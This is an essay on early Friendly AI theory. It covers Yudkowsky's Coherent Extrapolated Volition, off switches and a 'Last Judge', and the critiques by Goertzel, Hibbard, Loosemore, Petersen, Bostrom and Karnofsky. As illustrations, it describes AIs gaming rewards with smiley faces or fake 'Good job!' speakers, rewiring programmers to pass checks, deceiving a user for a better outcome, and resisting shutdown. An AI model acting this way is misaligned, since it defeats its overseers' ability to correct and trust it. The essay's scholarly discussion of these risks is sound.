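Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, as with Fred's rejection of his plan to kill Steve. At a long distance she would not understand the wish, however well anyone explained it.

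The AI next looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes have little spread or muddle, without strong opposition from others. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gave no formula, but if each group's weight were its size times the strength of its preference, 60% at strength 1 would count for 60 and 10% at strength 7 would count for 70.

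He had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the first two changes would correct, and others come from impulses that people wish they did not have. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This analogy does not estimate how much agreement an AI would find.

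Coherent wishes could then influence the AI's actions, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about, and greater distance and spread would weaken a wish's power to start things more than its power to stop them. Suppose there is an 80% probability that humanity's incomprehensible distant descendants would place a huge value on cheesecake. That is a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

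Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI should leave their options open. In a remark quoted on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI is limited to acting on the parts of those wishes that agree. It doesn't mean that the wishes are guaranteed to agree. Arbital gives the example of people who agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. A Friendly AI should prevent the destruction and leave the choice of toppings to them.

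### A question in place of a goal

With these steps, the goal system under CEV holds the question of what is worth doing and a definition of what would count as the answer, rather than an answer supplied by the programmers' moral theory. The world model has to find the answer. Yudkowsky wrote that the key was to set up the question so that approximating its answer became "a question of simple fact, to which simple Bayesian intelligence suffices." Estimating what Fred would want is then the same kind of work as estimating the mass of an electron, although far harder.

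The institute's later papers brought this idea to machine ethics, the academic field concerned with ethical behaviour in machines. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton pointed out that the field usually assumed machines would be less capable than people and that developers could improve them step by step within human society. These assumptions might fail for a machine at or above human level. Tarleton's *A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) presented CEV as an alternative to programming in any one ethical theory. Developers would instead build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have. Tarleton also described parts of the proposal that remained underspecified. Muehlhauser and Helm ended their 2012 paper by recommending the same family of theories, in which value depends on what people would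 prefer under ideal conditions.

Putting a question in the goal system could also help people with different values agree on an AI. Arbital compares them to two scientists, one who believes an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's number or a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, but they could agree to build one that weighs the evidence by Bayes' rule and prefers simpler hypotheses. The comparison is weaker for values, because two people's extrapolated wishes may differ, whereas electrons have only one mass. Arbital concedes this, but argues that before anyone knows the results, neither person can give outsiders a good reason to favour her wishes over everyone else's.

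The programmers still have to define the question, including what "knew more" means and which changes to a mind count as growing up. Arbital calls such terms "complicated and value-laden". A better world model will not correct a bad definition, but only calculate its implications more accurately. The definition was at least explicit enough to argue about, however. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected to much of the proposal but granted that it no longer relied on undefined terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken".

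In *Re: Collective Volition* (2004), a message to SL4, Yudkowsky rejected a reader's description of the collective volition as data for the AI to use. He did not see the AI as looking up humanity's wishes and then satisfying them. An AI with a constant goal of satisfying people's utility functions could succeed by altering people so that they were easily satisfied. Copying their utility functions into the AI would avoid this, but people do not have utility functions. They make choices that such a function describes badly, including whether to seek the best possible result or settle for one that is good enough.

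Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to predict what extrapolated humanity would *decide*, which is a broader question than what it would want. The AI would treat its own decision process as an approximation of humanity's. This makes the world model harder to separate from the goal system, because a prediction of what people would decide is also the AI's decision. Yudkowsky admitted he was not sure how to define this formally. The LessWrong wiki gives a simpler account, in which the extrapolation produces a utility function for the AI to use. This fits the expected utility formula, with the extrapolation supplying U, but it leaves out the decisions that led him to reject utility functions as a description of people.

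### An initial dynamic that may replace itself

The programmers would write only the first version of the extrapolation procedure, called the initial dynamic. They could work on it for years. It had to be precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complicated questions, but it did not have to be the best version. Once it worked, Yudkowsky wanted to ask it for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". The result might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or something that was not an AI at all. If people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system should shut itself down in an orderly way.

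This was Yudkowsky's answer to the errors that programmers were sure to make. If they programmed in ten moral principles and got one wrong, people might have to live with it forever. An AI running CEV would predict what people would later regret and change the rules first. But the initial dynamic makes this prediction itself, so if its model of regret is wrong, it may approve a bad successor with complete confidence. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

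While writing the paper, Yudkowsky had confused choosing a starting procedure, or "initial dynamic", with describing what he called a "Nice Place to Live", a world run by humanity's extrapolated wishes under a few rules that everyone could understand. Two days later he saw that the rules on coherence and influence belonged to the description of the Nice Place to Live. They required broad agreement before the AI did anything large, so they would also require it before anyone could change the rules. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could hardly ever abandon compromise if doing so required a compromise. He now wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The initial dynamic might still include the old rules, but only if they did not make it hard to replace.

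Yudkowsky took those rules out of the initial dynamic but kept the four changes to a mind and the plan for the procedure to rewrite itself. He also called the essay obsolete and said that for all he knew he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, but the paper doesn't fully support the claim on LessWrong's old wiki that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. The rules he moved included the caution about saying yes. Without them, the paper no longer has a settled method for turning billions of extrapolated wishes into the first important decision, which is what should replace the initial dynamic.

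### Stopping, switching off and the Last Judge

If spread and muddle make anyone's extrapolated wishes too uncertain, a young Friendly AI should not guess. It should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down. Yudkowsky wanted a failed extrapolation to fail "visibly and safely". The extrapolation might show that humanity wants nothing coherent, and he forbade the programmers to force a different answer. They could extrapolate further or try the steps in one other order, but they could not search through many procedures for an output they liked.

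The programmers could also stop the project. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. He reasoned that anyone who steered a running CEV would take over the world by choosing its future, while switching it off would leave humanity no worse off than before. If the programmers rejected the result, they might try a different base for the extrapolation, such as an idealized typical human with a push towards altruism. He would allow about three attempts, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he considered a team that needed more incompetent. The paper omits the technical side of Friendly AI, so it does not explain how to build an AI that would leave the off switch alone. Soares and colleagues could not solve that problem eleven years later.

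Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge to decide whether to use the switch. This person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge would protect people against a procedure that works as designed but not as its makers hoped. Allowing only one bit keeps the judge from writing a personal preference into the result. Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nobody else learns what the AI predicted.

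The judge's horror is unreliable evidence that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have questioned whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. But a judge who learned to ignore horror would be no use against a real disaster. He did not settle whether the design needed a judge. His general rule was to trust no part of the design until it had proved to work better than the programmers did, including at checking a Friendly AI. A later essay on LessWrong, *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, argues that working out what an AI should aim at is just as urgent even if there is a judge with an off switch.

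### Why there is no bill of rights

One reader was uncomfortable with the proposal and told Yudkowsky that if 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Nothing in the initial dynamic ruled this out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility but still refused to write in a list of rights, because the AI could learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. If most of extrapolated humanity did not share the belief, the programmers could protect the right only by imposing their own view on everyone. Yudkowsky also expected that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong.

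Yudkowsky tested this refusal by imagining that al-Qaeda was building the AI, with programmers who were skilled, sincere, and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is useless, since he would refuse, just as they would refuse to follow his bill of rights. The best advice either side could expect the other to accept is to extrapolate what people would want if they knew more and thought more, and to include everyone in the extrapolation. The argument works only on programmers who already fear they are wrong. Yudkowsky thought anyone else was likely to fail at the technical problem first and kill everybody.

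Yudkowsky also thought any short list would leave out too much. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them perfectly would disregard the rest. It might, for example, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about Friendly AI is that programmers should not write in a collection of values they like.

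He guessed that humanity's successor to the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all later systems. People might say afterwards that nobody should have put those rights to a vote.

### Why everyone shares one procedure

An AI could instead extrapolate each person separately and give everyone what he or she would want. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one, because people who each controlled only their own share could not change the rules that divided the world, so any mistake by the programmers would be permanent. A collective procedure could still decide later to divide the world among individuals. He said he would have preferred to start with individuals if the only possible change had been from individual to collective extrapolation.

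If the AI extrapolated each person separately, the programmers would also have to settle at once what counts as an individual. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's wishes might turn it into a strange and powerful infant, against the wishes of its parents and most other people. Under the collective procedure, people's extrapolated wishes would settle that case and could also determine whether chimpanzees get a vote.

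The programmers must choose whose wishes to extrapolate at the start. Arbital proposes including every living human, with equal weight. Other mammals might have alien preferences that people would regret serving, and animals or the dead could be added later if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored it. Living people can also support the project or fight it. A commenter on the page doubted that equal weight would prevent conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and because the rich, the old-fashioned and parents of large families could each argue for a different rule.

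Arbital also returns to the fear of a selfish majority, with a procedure that adds two checks:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes but does not act on them.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and lets them approve or reject the first result without changing it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated wishes decide on this second result too.
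4. If they reject that as well, the AI shuts down.

This protects the minority only if its members are among the contributors, and it gives the AI's sponsors a veto that other people lack. Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

The method of combining wishes can fail even if almost everyone is decent. Arbital had suggested a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for different views bargain and can use more of their influence on the issues they care about most. If they reach no deal, a random delegate becomes dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added an objection to this rule from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the other 99% would all provide the good future, refusing a deal has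 an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and wrote that anyone who could not reliably notice such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. By then he no longer recommended it for a first AI.

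## The opposing view: knowledge and goals cannot be built apart

CEV relies on the world model far more than the 2001 design did, but it still needs a goal system that programmers can specify and that keeps some property fixed as the AI's knowledge grows. Several AI researchers doubted that a working mind could have such a part. They expected an AI's goals to emerge from the same processes as its knowledge, so nobody could design or guarantee the goals separately. Karnofsky, the GiveWell analyst, by contrast, thought programmers could separate the two well enough to build a world model without a goal system.

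### Whether theory can predict a goal's stability

Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI called Novamente, was a friendly critic whose praise Yudkowsky printed at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. When Yudkowsky asked him to describe Novamente's goal system, Goertzel put it off because he found it hard to write about that part of the system "in isolation" (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*). This may have been because of the goal system's design. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, described it as a network whose higher elements are more abstract, so the AI's basic values would be very abstract and its derived values very concrete. If an abstract value gets its content from the concepts below it, the AI changes what it values whenever it revises those concepts.

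In May 2002 Goertzel made a more general argument on the SL4 mailing list. He described a mind as a complex nonlinear dynamical system, one whose parts interact so strongly that small changes can have large effects, and said the stability of such systems is hard to predict from first principles. He thought all the arguments about AI goals, including his own, were as informal as the ones people made about the stability of weather systems before Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Even with that work, nobody can predict the stability of a particular weather system in detail. Goertzel expected the real study of goal stability to begin when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

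Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving AI, unlike the weather, makes choices. Someone who sees a mind's self-improvement as random drift will overlook the forces that make it more than drift, and a designer has to understand those forces to build them.

Yudkowsky was right that an AI might keep its goal steady by checking each proposed change against it, even if nobody could predict the AI's individual thoughts. A thermostat similarly keeps a room's temperature steady by responding to every deviation, although the heated air moves chaotically. But a seed AI, unlike a thermostat, can rewrite itself, including the part that does the checking and the concepts that define its goal. Yudkowsky described what a stable design would need but did not show that any actual design had it.

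Ten years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave three reasons to doubt that anyone could prove an AI Friendly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad, human-like abilities.) The proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. Unless the proof held in every possible environment, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, and physics has no complete and consistent theory. Goertzel and Pitt proposed improving the odds of Friendliness instead, for example by teaching an AI ethics in stages that suit its development and keeping its first rounds of self-improvement slow and closely supervised.

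Goertzel and Pitt still wanted an AI to have explicit top-level goals. They thought that a human "goal" is only a useful description, because people drop goals, pursue conflicting ones and misjudge which ones they are pursuing. They did not want a more powerful machine to work that way. But they warned that an AI might not pursue its explicit goals, since other processes inside it could push its behaviour the other way. They proposed embedding each goal in a network of related concepts. If the network described the goal well enough, it might keep influencing the AI in much the same way even after the goal itself was gone. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to make goals stable by tying them to knowledge, while Yudkowsky looked for something that would stay the same as the knowledge changed.

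### Values learned from human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought an AI should get its values through training. In 2001 he proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that bring a reward. The reward would be human happiness, which the AI would recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, whose ambiguities he thought nobody could resolve. He believed human brains work by reinforcement and that reasoning evolved to help them learn. On that view, a single learning process produces both a mind's picture of the world and its values.

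Yudkowsky's standard objection used the example of an AI that wants smiles and fills space with tiny smiley faces. When he and Hibbard argued about it by email in June 2006, Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent because it requires an AI intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. He argued that reinforcement learning poses no threat if it cannot produce intelligence, and that if it can, the AI will recognize people at least as well as people do.

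Yudkowsky answered that discriminating between things is different from classifying them. Any program can discriminate between two pictures by checking whether their pixels match. To classify pictures, it needs a rule for which ones belong together, and the pictures do not contain that rule. In his example, programmers train an AI on three human smiles labeled positive and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars labeled negative. The AI is then given 18 new things, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. The rule "a smiling human" accepts two of them, and the rule "anything shaped like a smile" accepts five. Both rules fit all 15 training examples. Those examples are logically compatible with all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways of sorting the new things. Greater intelligence does not lead the AI to the rule its programmers had in mind unless something directs it to look for that rule.

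Hibbard replied that people face the same problem and still understand one another, because they broadly agree on how to classify things. He argued that an AI could learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications, and that hardly anyone would classify a molecular smiley face as human. By then he had dropped the hard-wired recognition of happiness from his 2001 proposal. In a 2004 paper, he had the AI keep learning what happiness is so that it could adapt as people changed. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise in recognizing human agreement, since the AI might build tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" and treat the sound as agreement.

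Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "human". But it could know that people would reject the speakers and still build them, if its reward depended on the sound. Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes that an AI's knowledge can keep improving while the rule behind its reward stays as it was after training, whereas Hibbard assumed that both would improve together. Neither had a system capable enough to test this. Yudkowsky added in 2011 that an AI whose training had somehow ruled out every smiley face and smiling doll would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as it could make. That is a good reason not to choose smiles as the target, but it does not show that an AI would mislearn a better one.

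Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, even one built to his own design, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could offer. He also doubted that a reinforcement learner could have the provable invariants Yudkowsky wanted, because effective learning depends on unpredictable steps such as genetic mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". Yudkowsky later wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He made no exception for external reference semantics, but he stood by some of the book's criticisms of other methods.

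### An AI that knows its goal is absurd

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) took Hibbard's charge of inconsistency further. MIRI had published a scenario in which a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observed that most people would question the sanity of anyone who suggested this, and he found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it had the same idea.

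He blamed an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which an AI acts on any conclusion it reaches, even if it has evidence that its reasoning went wrong. But a superintelligence would know many ways it could be wrong. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop. If the AI's engineers protest against the jars, their protest is evidence of such a mistake, and an AI that replied "I don't care" would be ignoring what it knew about itself.

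Loosemore thought that the problem affected only one type of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Its symbols have clear meanings, and a goal-management system represents goals in those symbols and maximizes expected utility. His alternative, swarm relaxation, is closer to a neural network. Many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. The system's motives would form in the same way. Each decision would then depend on a great deal of context, and one badly worded goal would be less likely to ruin everything. Loosemore counted the world's roughly seven billion people as general intelligences of the swarm relaxation type, and he counted none of the logical type.

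Loosemore predicted that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm, which would make it safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the essay on LessWrong, says more cautiously that the AI would make itself "(probably) safer".

Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of objection in 2011. He thought that people who make it imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and kindly corrects the programmers' mistakes. He favoured writing code that checks the AI's plans against the programmers' intentions, but programmers can get that code wrong too. The AI might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains, as the AI in his 2001 dialogue offered to do. Loosemore asked why an AI that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. That is a fair objection to this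 scenario, as long as the check covers every action. A LessWrong reader replied to Loosemore that the scenarios were only illustrations. Designers can probably guard against any particular failure, but they cannot expect to foresee every one.

Loosemore's argument works if the AI's goal is something it can be wrong about. Under external reference semantics, the programmers' protests would be evidence that they did not mean jars by "happiness", and a competent AI would drop the plan. But if its goal is to maximize dopamine in human brains, it is like the AI of Soares and colleagues that looks for the most satisfying drug. However much it doubts its reasoning, it will find no error, because the jars really would increase dopamine. Similarly, a couple who learn that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children do not usually conclude that contraception is a mistake.

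### Learning a final goal by reasoning

Perhaps few goals are as simple as the dopamine example suggests. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, pointed out that even "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long or clips in a computer simulation. It also doesn't specify whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. Programmers cannot answer every such question beforehand, so the AI has to learn what its final goal is.

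The philosopher Steve Petersen saw a difficulty here that he traced to David Hume. To learn a better final goal, an AI needs a standard for judging one goal better than another. If it has such a standard, that was its real final goal all along. If it has none, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen proposed coherence as the standard. The AI would look for the version of its goal that best fits its beliefs, its other aims and the means available. He thought coherence was substantial enough to guide this search but too formal to count as a goal itself. In a single process, the AI would use its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide which beliefs were worth pursuing.

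He went on to argue that such an AI would probably behave ethically:

1. A coherent agent needs its future selves to share its goals. Petersen borrowed the case of Hortense, who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. When the day comes she will care about the pain and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.
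2. Software can copy and alter itself easily. An AI would therefore see no sharp line between its own future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The AI would see its human designers as predecessors in the same way. It would ask why they wanted paperclips, and would make useful ones.
4. The designers' goals are bound up with those of other people, so the AI would look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen considered this to be ethical reasoning, or close to it, and similar to CEV.

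The third step is the weakest. An AI that wants its successors to share its goal need not adopt its makers' goal, just as parents who hope to pass on their religion need not return to their grandparents'. It might treat its designers' reasons as part of its history. Petersen acknowledged the objection that a thoroughly coherent agent could be a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also conceded that the argument fails if programmers can specify a goal completely, such as making paperclips of an exact alloy, shape and size. He gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

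### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) had already given the most general reply to such arguments in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends.

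Bostrom's argument relies heavily on this narrow definition. He was willing to grant that someone like Hortense is irrational, but thought she could still be an excellent planner. Petersen disagreed, because she has to scheme against herself every week. Bostrom also allowed that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine might predict and plan superbly without the faculty that such understanding requires. He did not need Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, since an agent could have a desire strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs.

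Bostrom stated several limits to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complex goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Most importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. Bostrom noted that it could still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for engineers who knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis also leaves open how often a given method of building AI would produce each combination. It therefore contradicts the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but not the claim that a particular way of learning about people would produce good goals most of the time.

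The thesis also doesn't imply that an AI has a separate goal system. Bostrom thought it could be true even of a machine so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs or desires. Goertzel could accept it and still believe that nobody can design a mind's goals apart from its concepts. The institute's plan required its programmers to be able to choose a combination of intelligence and goals and build it, which is much harder than showing that the combination is possible.

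### A world model without goals

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that the institute had finished its AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its Friendliness. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. The programmers might have written down their values incorrectly, or the values might be disastrous in some unforeseen way. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that showed up only after the AI had made large changes to its surroundings. He thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way.

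Karnofsky wanted the institute to consider what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and try again. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximize anything in the world.

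Nearly all software already allowed programmers to separate the calculation from the action, so he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect it. Researchers could also use a tool to test a utility function before giving it to an agent. He recognized that somebody might build an agent anyway in a race for power, but did not expect such a person to slow down for a theory of Friendliness.

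A tool would leave part of the extrapolation to its user. It could show Fred what is in each box and let him change his request, which works as long as he can understand what it shows him and tell a good plan from a bad one.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) had argued that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what to investigate, pick one answer out of a vast number and perhaps improve its own code. People overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who says that it is 7:30 is not aware of pursuing a goal, but he had to turn his head, a skill he learned as an infant, to look at a watch he once chose to buy. Karnofsky found the argument vague and thought it did not address ordinary software, which searches and selects without being an agent.

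Yudkowsky's essay also considers confining such a machine with a goal. If its programmers assign infinite negative utility to any effect on the world except through its answers, every option scores minus infinity, because the machine cannot avoid having other effects. Its spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly, and chaotic processes can turn tiny movements into large ones. The goal therefore gives the machine no basis for choosing between options. The programmers would have to define which effects count, which Yudkowsky considered a substantial problem in Friendly AI.

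In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky concentrated on the tool's second step, "Summarize this in a user-friendly manner," which is easy to say in English. A programmer trying to write it as mathematics might tell the machine to choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the machine instead chose the explanation that led to the best outcome, it might do better by telling him something false.

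Yudkowsky also questioned whether software usually waits for human approval, since computers reallocate memory and factory robots move without it. He accepted that a tool that did not modify itself would avoid some problems, if anyone could build one, but he thought building it would require mostly the same skills as building a Friendly agent.

Some of this dispute comes from two meanings of "goal". As Yudkowsky argued, a machine that searches for good answers needs a standard to guide its search. Karnofsky claimed that such a machine need not try to make anything happen outside itself. Google Maps ranks routes by distance and traffic, but it does not choose what to display by predicting what the driver will do. Programmers who keep the display that simple keep much of the safety Karnofsky wanted. But some plans are too complicated for a fixed display, and programmers lose that safety if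 they let the machine choose how to explain those plans by predicting how people will react.

### What the evidence has to decide

In 2012 nobody had an AI capable enough to settle these disputes. They come down to questions that experiments could help answer:

- **Does an AI's goal stay the same while its knowledge and code change?** Yudkowsky thought that the right design could ensure this. Goertzel thought that theory could not predict it, so researchers would have to observe it.
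- **When an AI learns a value from examples, does it apply the value to new cases as people would?** Hibbard expected this to improve with intelligence. Yudkowsky expected a more capable AI to find more cases in which its learned rule and the intended one differ.
- **Does an AI that understands what its makers meant also act on it?** Loosemore and Petersen give reasons to expect this of at least some systems. An AI that correctly predicted its makers' objections and went ahead anyway would count against them. The opposite result would not refute the orthogonality thesis, but it would make the thesis less important in practice.
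- **Can a machine answer very hard questions without choosing its answers for their effects on people?** Karnofsky's proposal depends on this, and so does any plan to have a predictor work out what humanity would want.

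## What the institute gave up when AI came to be trained

In the decade after 2012, engineers built their most capable AI systems by training them, as Hibbard had proposed, rather than writing each part by hand. These systems were neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers write a training procedure, usually gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the program's errors. They do not write the knowledge or the aims that the program ends up with. MIRI changed its plans several times during these years and finally gave up on building an AI. Yudkowsky had already dropped some of his early ideas for reasons unrelated to training.

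### What Yudkowsky dropped before deep learning

In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, one of several autobiographical posts from September 2008 about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that as late as 1999 he would have refused to define intelligence. He had seen researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, build a simple theorem-prover and announce that they had implemented intelligence. His refusal kept him from doing the same, but it also left him without a precise way to ask what his own designs would do.

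In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls that in late 2002, after an insight into optimization, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, to the extent they were coherent, they would have destroyed the world. He decided he had to stop and admit, "I'm not ready to write code." The admission lowered his status among other AI researchers. They respected people who had code or who claimed to need only money, but had no category for someone who intended to build a general AI and was still working out how.

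Yudkowsky criticized his 2001 self on narrower grounds. By then he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but pressed on because he did not feel that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt. The post does not go through the 2001 goal system and reject its parts. In 2002 he stopped believing he was ready to build an AI, but he still intended to build one.

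Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years after the post, objected in the comments. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the work to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would finish first. One reply was that Friendly AI problems are AI problems with the unstable solutions ruled out, and that "Do the right thing" is "not a module, it is the AI." On this view, nobody could add a good goal system to a machine that was already intelligent. The machine's parts could still have separate jobs, but its designers would have to plan the whole machine around those jobs.

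### Where a Friendly AI could use trained parts

In early 2013, MIRI loosened its commitment to building the AI. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, agreed on a new mission statement with Yudkowsky and quoted it in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Under the statement, MIRI would do research, raise public awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human AI with "humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never need to build one, and noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of doing so first. He wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI or an equivalent group creating the AI.

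That October the two men discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two outside researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. (Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) In MIRI's transcript (2014), Yudkowsky describes the mission as "just go do it." He thought the AI had to come from a project that had worried about safety from the beginning, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement". He had never had much hope of going to another team decades later with results that would make its AI safe.

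In 2013 Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI wanted something more like autopilot software, whose engineers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee how it will behave. Muehlhauser therefore already expected that people in a hurry would build AI in a way that did not suit the institute's designs. MIRI was preparing for a slower route that it hoped someone would take.

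Amodei doubted that an AI would become dangerous by including a network trained to recognize objects, even though engineers cannot see how the network recognizes them. He asked whether MIRI would put a visual module into a Friendly AI if Google had trained one about as good as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to do so if people understood the learning algorithm, the learned values were separate from it, and the module could not make decisions about what to do.

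Yudkowsky argued that, in general, a designer can be less rigorous about the parts of an AI that work out what is true than about the parts that choose its actions. If one part suggests proofs and another can tell whether a proof is valid, it hardly matters where the suggestions come from, unless the source is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its confinement. He was much more nervous about a system that mutates its policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever work best. If those policies also controlled how the AI modified itself, he thought people might need another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of it.

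The distinction between world model and goal system had become a rule about where an AI could contain components that nobody could interpret. Training was acceptable for much of the world model, but the goal system and the part that rewrites the AI needed more care. AI companies later ignored this rule by training a single network first to predict text and then to choose actions.

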